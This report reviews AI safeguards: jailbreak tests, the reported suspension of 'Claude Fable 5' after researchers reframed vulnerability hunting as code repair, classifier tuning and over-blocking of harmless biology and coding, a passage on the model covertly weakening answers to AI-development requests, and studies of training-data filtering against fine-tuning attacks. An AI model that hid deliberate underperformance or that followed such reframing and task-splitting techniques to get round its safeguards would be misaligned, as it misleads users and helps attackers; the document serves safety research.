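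As a remedy, FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the test results. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date protection, so that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks in the collection reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet the standard. Its recommended defences include filters on prompts and answers, checks on the model's reasoning and activations, and training that stops a user's instructions from overriding the developer's.

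Two companies' models resisted all 1,500 combinations, so the standard is achievable. Meeting it may take a long time, since Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Meeting it doesn't prove that a model is secure, however. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report, which helps them fix the weaknesses but also lets them train against these particular building blocks. A model could then pass without becoming much better at resisting new ones.

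### What a patch removes

Developers can often block the exact text of a published jailbreak with a blocklist. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their suffixes before publishing and expected the printed examples to stop working. Timm and colleagues likewise assumed that companies had already dealt with widely shared prompts, so they rarely copied one word for word and instead wrote new versions based on the same ideas. Their success against Grok and Gemini suggests that the idea behind a jailbreak often still works after the original wording stops working.

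A particular jailbreak string transfers unreliably between models, as Meade and colleagues found, and a company can block it once it becomes known. But the underlying technique, such as a false claim of authority, can work on models from different companies and on later versions of the same model. To stop it, a developer has to train the model or its filters on many variations, and even then a new combination may get through.

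Some companies don't block even the exact text of a known jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in May. It refused every direct request about weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. But a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two attacks that the researchers developed themselves took about 45 minutes and two and a half hours, and succeeded 99.6% of the time.

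The 2026 test used DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could still add a filter to that service, but the shared jailbreak will keep working on downloaded copies of the model. The provider of a closed model can change the version everyone uses, as Anthropic did after a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

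## Claude Fable 5: a jailbreak, a suspension and a patch

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report from Amazon researchers on a way past its safeguards. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and brought it back on July 1 with a new classifier. It stops the reported technique almost every time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic has since loosened its filters twice, and has published far more about the harmless requests they no longer block than about the harmful ones they miss.

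### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations that defend important software. Because the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic added filters to the public version, built much like its constitutional classifiers. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a filter flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that a reward programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

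Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers got the model to identify vulnerabilities in software, a task the filters were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

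At about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and worked on other companies' models too. Shortly after 5 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. These barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

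### Conflicting accounts of the decision

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company argued that no leading company could release a new model if such findings justified a recall. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had made a weaker claim to Axios, that the government had received several notices and did not object.

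The official was right that Anthropic expected jailbreaks, since the company had said so at launch. Every leading model can be jailbroken, so that alone doesn't explain why the government acted against one company. Another official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none reached the level of Mythos.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. His account is compatible with the others if Jassy's call prompted the evaluation. None of the accounts gives the evaluation's results. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after a dispute over which foreign companies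 could use Mythos. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order. Amazon said publicly that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

### What the Amazon researchers obtained

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

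A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the repairs as a list of weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them hurt defenders.

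This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's paper gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models might not have kept up on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it had a large commercial interest in that conclusion. The government seems to have worried more about the filter's failure than about these answers, since the same filter restricted the public's access to a much more capable model.

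### One technique and its class

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes insufficient, which led to further fixes. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because a filter can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

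The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters quote a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's paper and blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the patch doesn't stop people from getting those answers. It helps because it nearly always stops the technique from working on the stronger model, which might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

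The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the paper. That technique belongs to a wider class of requests for defensive work whose results would also help an attacker, and these requests can vary as much as programming tasks do. Moussouris thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

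Anthropic later moved towards Moussouris's view. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which allowed much of what had counted as a bypass in June. The filters still block searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

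### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and all requests for real attack tools score at least 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would catch them all, but a jailbreak that lowered a request's score from 0.8 to 0.6 would get it through. A threshold of 0.5 would still block it.

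The drawback is that the filter now blocks everything in the margin between 0.5 and 0.8, including a debugging question that scores 0.6. The same jailbreak would lower that question's score to 0.4 and let it through. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak because it defeats the filter but gives access only to material in the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it.

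Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, which is debatable for the exploit demonstration. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its filters should block, in which developing exploits counts as "high-risk dual use", well above the low-risk work that makes up most of the margin. Anthropic could still call the demonstration minor because weaker models could write the exploit too, so whether a jailbreak is minor depends partly on what other models can do.

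### Learning from a few examples

Researchers had already studied how to patch a filter after a new attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues argued that because no defence stops every jailbreak, developers should get better at blocking new ones soon after they appear. In their method, a language model uses a few examples of an attack to write many similar ones, and the developer then trains the defence on all of them.

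The best version fine-tuned a prompt filter on just one example of each attack strategy. It cut the success rate of those attacks by a factor of more than 240, but that of variants outside the training set by a factor of only a little over 15. Attacks that originally worked half the time would then succeed about 0.2% and 3% of the time, respectively. The models in the study are now old, but the difference between the two factors is a useful measure of how much harder it is to block a class of attacks than a known technique.

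Amazon's technique is hard to stop with this method. Many jailbreaks from 2024 had an unusual form, such as an elaborate role-play or a cipher, so a filter could learn to recognise them without blocking much else. The requests to Fable 5 looked like ordinary requests to fix code. Thousands of generated prompts like them would mostly match what programmers ask every day, so a filter trained to block them would also block legitimate requests.

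To respond quickly, a developer also has to find out about the attack. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and after the suspension it opened a new reporting programme for outside researchers. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The directive was withdrawn after 18 days, but that period included negotiations and tests by several agencies, so it is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier.

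### Four criteria for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The question soon affected others. By late June, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar concerns about cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic has proposed a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores four things:

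- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks it works on
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

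Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's tests would put Amazon's technique at level 0, even though it was easy to use and newspapers had described it. An official who thought it might reveal flaws that only Fable 5 could find would score it higher for capability gain. The scale would therefore not have settled the dispute, but both sides would have learned from it which question to test. A jailbreak also scores lower on the scale as other models improve. This is sensible for judging a single finding, but if several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of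 each could score low because the others offer the same help.

### Fewer false alarms

Users complained about the filters from the first day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling them "a little too trigger-happy". She also reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made those restrictions visible too.

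Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. That share was probably well above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers had refused, though one figure counts sessions and the other counts traffic.

Blocking was most extreme in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Useful and dangerous biology can also be hard to tell apart. For instance, the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom.

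On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Staff had rewritten its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests involving professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

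Fable 5.1, released on September 1, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives. Some of that reduction comes from the new permission to search source code, not from a more accurate classifier. The filters are still more likely to block a request than those on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

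### What is known about missed requests

A classifier that blocks fewer requests may have become more accurate or merely more lenient. To tell which, a developer has to measure how many harmful requests get through before and after the change. Karne did this when retraining Qwen3Guard and found that recall fell somewhat as false alarms dropped.

Anthropic gave no such figure for the August change in biology. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The update may have reduced safety very little, but we can't tell that from the 85% figure.

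There is more evidence for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new filters scored almost perfectly on a set of harmful examples. They also held up about as well as Fable 5's against an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times, see what the filters blocked, and change its approach. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information for only two, both dual-use.

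The model behind the filters became slightly easier to misuse. Without production filters or the instructions Anthropic adds on its chat website, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer to 5.3% of plainly harmful requests, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. With those instructions, both rates were about 0.5%. Anthropic grades strictly, and some answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use while giving practical details.

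*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an outside study, found a larger change. Franco attacked both versions with the same 7,826 harmful requests. One attack reworded each request once, using a persuasive argument. The other searched through many rewordings and kept those that worked best. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

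| Share of attacks that succeeded | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| One persuasive rewording | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, counting only prompts that got a reply | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Both attacks, cybersecurity only | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Part of the rise may be due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. This explains much of the difference under search, but not the difference under persuasion, which remains large after excluding unanswered prompts.

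Most of the extra successes were in subjects such as fraud, insults and psychological manipulation, which the cybersecurity and biology filters don't cover. In cybersecurity, successes rose from 4 to 17 out of about 1,450 attempts, still a very low rate. The study is good evidence that a new version of a model can be easier to jailbreak than the old one, but weak evidence that the looser cybersecurity filter let much more through. It had no separate category for biology, so it can't fill the gap left by the August update.

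### Other reported jailbreaks

Other jailbreaks besides Amazon's were reported in the first week. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for such findings, worked on Fable 5 at launch. The equivalent figures were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. This is a large improvement, but the count doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. Another researcher claimed a jailbreak within days of the release. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, writes that Anthropic examined the examples and said that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

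By September 1, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. This does not mean that nobody had found a universal one. To count as critical on Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak must also be easy to discover and turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took months of expert work might not qualify.

Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack its safeguards, made the most informative attempts on Fable 5.1. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. They found no universal jailbreak, but in ten sessions they made some progress by splitting the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, as in the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the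 steps that turned the harmless-looking pieces into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. If so, Fable 5.1 contributed little, but the system card reports no test of that expectation.

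## Deep Ignorance: models trained without dual-use biology

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and change its filters, but a company that publishes a model's weights has to rely on safeguards built into the weights. Fine-tuning easily undoes refusal training, so researchers have tried sturdier safeguards, including "unlearning" methods meant to erase hazardous knowledge after training. Further training has consistently undone these too, within at most several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of related samples fully restored knowledge that one kind of unlearning had seemed to remove, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

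The alternative is data filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, mainly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models from scratch on data without text about dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. The models stayed ignorant of the subject through far more additional training than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use hazardous facts that a user supplied, and by late 2026 the lead author worried that the study had been too optimistic.

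### Sorting 410 million documents

Training began with about 410 million English web documents, containing 500 billion tokens. A final stage, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and exam-style questions.

The team first sorted documents using a keyword list. To build it, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had linked to biological threats, then dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data, including 91.6% of the web documents. In the full pipeline, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents then classified the remaining documents, about 34.5 million.

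The list rarely misses hazardous text, but it flags a lot of harmless text too, since it only matches words. On labelled test documents it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, yet 56% of everything it flagged was harmless. The classifier's job is to rescue those documents. Because it reads only what the list has flagged, it adds little to the cost. The whole pipeline, including the work of generating labelled examples, took this share of the computing needed to train one model:

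$$\frac{2.62\times10^{20}}{3.14\times10^{22}}\approx 0.83\%$$

The study's two main filtered models used the classifier less than this suggests. The "strong filter" dropped every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak filter" did the same with the web documents and used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The team replaced these with documents that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still train on a normal amount of science.

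Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, some documents were repeated to reach that total. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the training runs, which is a small sum for a leading developer but far more than most academic groups can spend on one experiment.

### Questions that are hard to guess

Deep Ignorance measures the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy for the knowledge a weapons maker would need. They cover closely related material, but the answers are themselves fairly harmless.

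Many of the questions were easy to guess. Random guessing among four options gets 25% right, while always picking the longest answer gets 46%. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left 868.

They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. For a question q, it gives each possible answer a the score

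$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability the model gives to each one. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from losing merely because they have more tokens. This format suited 1,076 of the questions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
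|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Dual-use biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the answer options were scored separately, but when the options were shown, they still kept around half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from multiple-choice test-taking skill that the team's clean-up had missed. The strong filter did no better than the weak one overall, and gaps of one or two points mean little with about a thousand questions.

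To test whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer exam questions, the team trained the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 more questions, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on dual-use biology, so the gap stayed the same.

General knowledge hardly changed. The weak-filter model has a higher average on the last four tests, almost entirely because of its LAMBADA score. The extra exam practice also raised LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, so they seem to change easily for reasons unrelated to biology.

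The unfiltered model had little dual-use biology knowledge for filtering to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full question set. On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 64.6%. The questions also test facts, while misuse would take planning and laboratory skill, which the study didn't measure.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

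Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a safeguard withstands before it stops working. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning their models on 24,453 papers about the subjects they had filtered out. The fine-tuning covered the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps.

For comparison, the team gave the unfiltered model a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. It trains small additions to the network on two kinds of text. On harmless text, the activations have to stay as they were. On harmful text, training pushes the new activations h′ away from the direction of the original ones, h, by lowering their cosine similarity:

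$$\cos(h,h')=\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if h were (3, 4), a vector of (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to it. Later parts of the network then receive a scrambled signal whenever the subject comes up.

Circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well before anyone tampered with the weights. Circuit breaking was better when the model saw the answer options and when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. Filtering was better when each option was scored separately and when the prompt contained automatically generated attack text, like the suffixes Zou and colleagues developed.

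By the team's estimate, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking. O'Brien (2026), the lead author, writes in a series of short online posts that the filtered models' scores did improve with fine-tuning but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Casper's comment in the University of Oxford's announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" was therefore too strong.

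The team then repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology didn't change. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model, and almost any retraining can disturb the mechanism that suppresses it. Businesses routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so a company could disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

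The filtered models had one surprising weakness, an attack that directly altered their activations. It raised their multiple-choice scores when the prompt showed the answer options, but not when each option was scored separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to this attack and to the worked examples.

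### What the attack costs

The 10,000-step attack was longer than any in the ten earlier studies O'Brien and colleagues compared, where the longest ran for 3,000 steps. Some of those studies had no reason to continue because the safeguards had already failed. This test ended at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show how many steps the filtered models would have needed to catch up.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one training run would take about $50 of computing and conclude that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100. They assume that 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, which O'Brien and colleagues didn't find in the original study. They also take that study's figure of 17 hours on two chips to cover all four runs. If each run took that long, one would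 cost about $170. Neither issue makes the attack expensive, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

Deep Ignorance places more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The datasets and questions for WMDP, a harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. This is plausible, but the 24,453 papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker wouldn't have to write everything from scratch. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how the effort of collecting hazardous data relates to the results of training on it.

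Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of ordinary text. This made the models worse at predictions about viruses but barely changed their other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and it cost between $47 and $79 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

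### Hazardous facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without dual-use biology could still answer questions about it when the prompt included the relevant information. A language model wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about dual-use biology. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

The filtered models answered well when given an abstract that contained the answer. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because the method disrupts their processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. This is the best argument for using both defences. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences worked.

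In 2025 the team thought this mattered less than it might seem, because anyone who can find a hazardous page with a search tool can also read it without a model's help. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument and now thinks it was a product of the chatbots of the time. O'Brien can write code unaided but still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. An agent could likewise help people who already have the right papers but lack the time or skill to act on them.

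O'Brien now calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that the study "painted a too rosy picture". The study did report the failures, so O'Brien is mostly criticising its emphasis. O'Brien wants developers to find ways to stop models from learning hazardous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt, and considers this an open scientific problem that more filtering won't solve.

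The same weakness can be useful in a closed model, because a provider could train the model without hazardous biology and connect it to a database of the missing material only for users it has vetted.

### Making the subject harder to relearn

Training a model on false information about dual-use biology might be a stronger defence than only filtering out the accurate information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the advanced material with school-level cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training.

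Training on the false papers didn't work. The models learned slightly more slowly under fine-tuning when the test showed the answer options, but on other measures the false papers raised scores more often than they lowered them. The team suspects that biology-like text helped the models guess. The errors were also made up separately for each passage, so they didn't form a consistent set of false claims that a model could learn.

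A more direct method has done better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then used some of the removed documents to push the model the wrong way. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that adjusted the weights θ to make medical text less predictable. In simplified form it is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

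where ℓ is the penalty for predicting medical text badly, η is the usual size of a step and c makes this one three to five times larger. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model then needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
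| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest model size, suppression multiplied the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needed by about 20, from roughly one novel's worth of text to twenty. An attacker would still find that easy. Filtering alone did not become harder to undo as the models grew.

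### Why the counts differ so much

The 100,000 tokens in that table are about 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million that O'Brien's filtered models withstood. The models differ in size and training, but the definition of success probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi measure resistance as

$$R=\min\{\,n : \ell(\theta_n)\le \ell(\bar\theta)\,\}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the filtered model after n tokens of fine-tuning, $\bar\theta$ is the unfiltered model, and ℓ is the penalty on medical papers. The unfiltered model learned medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model can catch up partly by learning how medical papers are written, which takes far less text than learning medicine.

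Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) guarded against this by including ordinary scientific papers in every model's training data. They then fine-tuned filtered models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. The small models recovered much of the missing knowledge, but the largest, with 5 billion parameters, gained little. This was a modest attack, though, and the researchers expect a larger one to succeed at least in part.

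Filtering's advantage over unlearning is also less settled than O'Brien's tenfold figure suggests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, while undoing the removal of individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller benefit from filtering by token, which was about twice as resistant as document filtering at their largest model size.

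### Larger models

Developers of leading models need to know whether filtering still works at their scale, and two of these studies found that its effect grows with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. For token filtering, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Roland and colleagues left out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's skill in any subject is mostly general skill with language, which filtering doesn't affect, while more of a larger model's skill is specialist knowledge.

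All these models are still much smaller than the leading ones. Readers of O'Brien's posts also objected that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it is allowed to know. A model that can find new results in mathematics might well work out some of them. O'Brien's 2025 models were too weak to test this objection seriously, and O'Brien now expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but fail as models improve.

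### Harms that need no rare knowledge

Filtering has been much less effective against abusive or generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two small models from an earlier study, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data with toxic and harmful material removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to jailbreak with prompts full of examples.

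The team's explanation is that filtering removes precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no such knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from ordinary text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. If that is right, filtering offers little protection against fraud or harassment, which make up much of the material in jailbreak tests.

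A related worry is that a model may need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. The model whose training data was filtered by whole document, as O'Brien's team did, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents may therefore find refusal training harder.

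### Useful science that disappears too

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. The strong filter dropped any document with at least two such terms, so it must have removed a lot of ordinary medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues also built a laxer filter, which removed documents only if the classifier rated them more likely hazardous than not. It dropped 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed.

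General exams covering dozens of subjects are a poor way to detect such a loss. Glarou and Jaggi tested neighbouring subjects separately. In their largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the penalty on medical questions by 1.27. The penalty on biology questions rose by 0.44, about a third as much, even though they were trying to keep biology. Other subjects barely changed.

Finer filtering is one remedy. When Rathi and Radford removed words and phrases, their models lost less biology for the same loss of medicine. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing what a model learned back to the training text, fine-tuned the released strong-filter model from *Deep Ignorance* on 130 million tokens, mostly dual-use biology. Leaving out the 10% of tokens that the tool rated most influential hurt the model's learning about 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%. If hazardous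 knowledge is that concentrated, a precise filter could spare most of the surrounding science.

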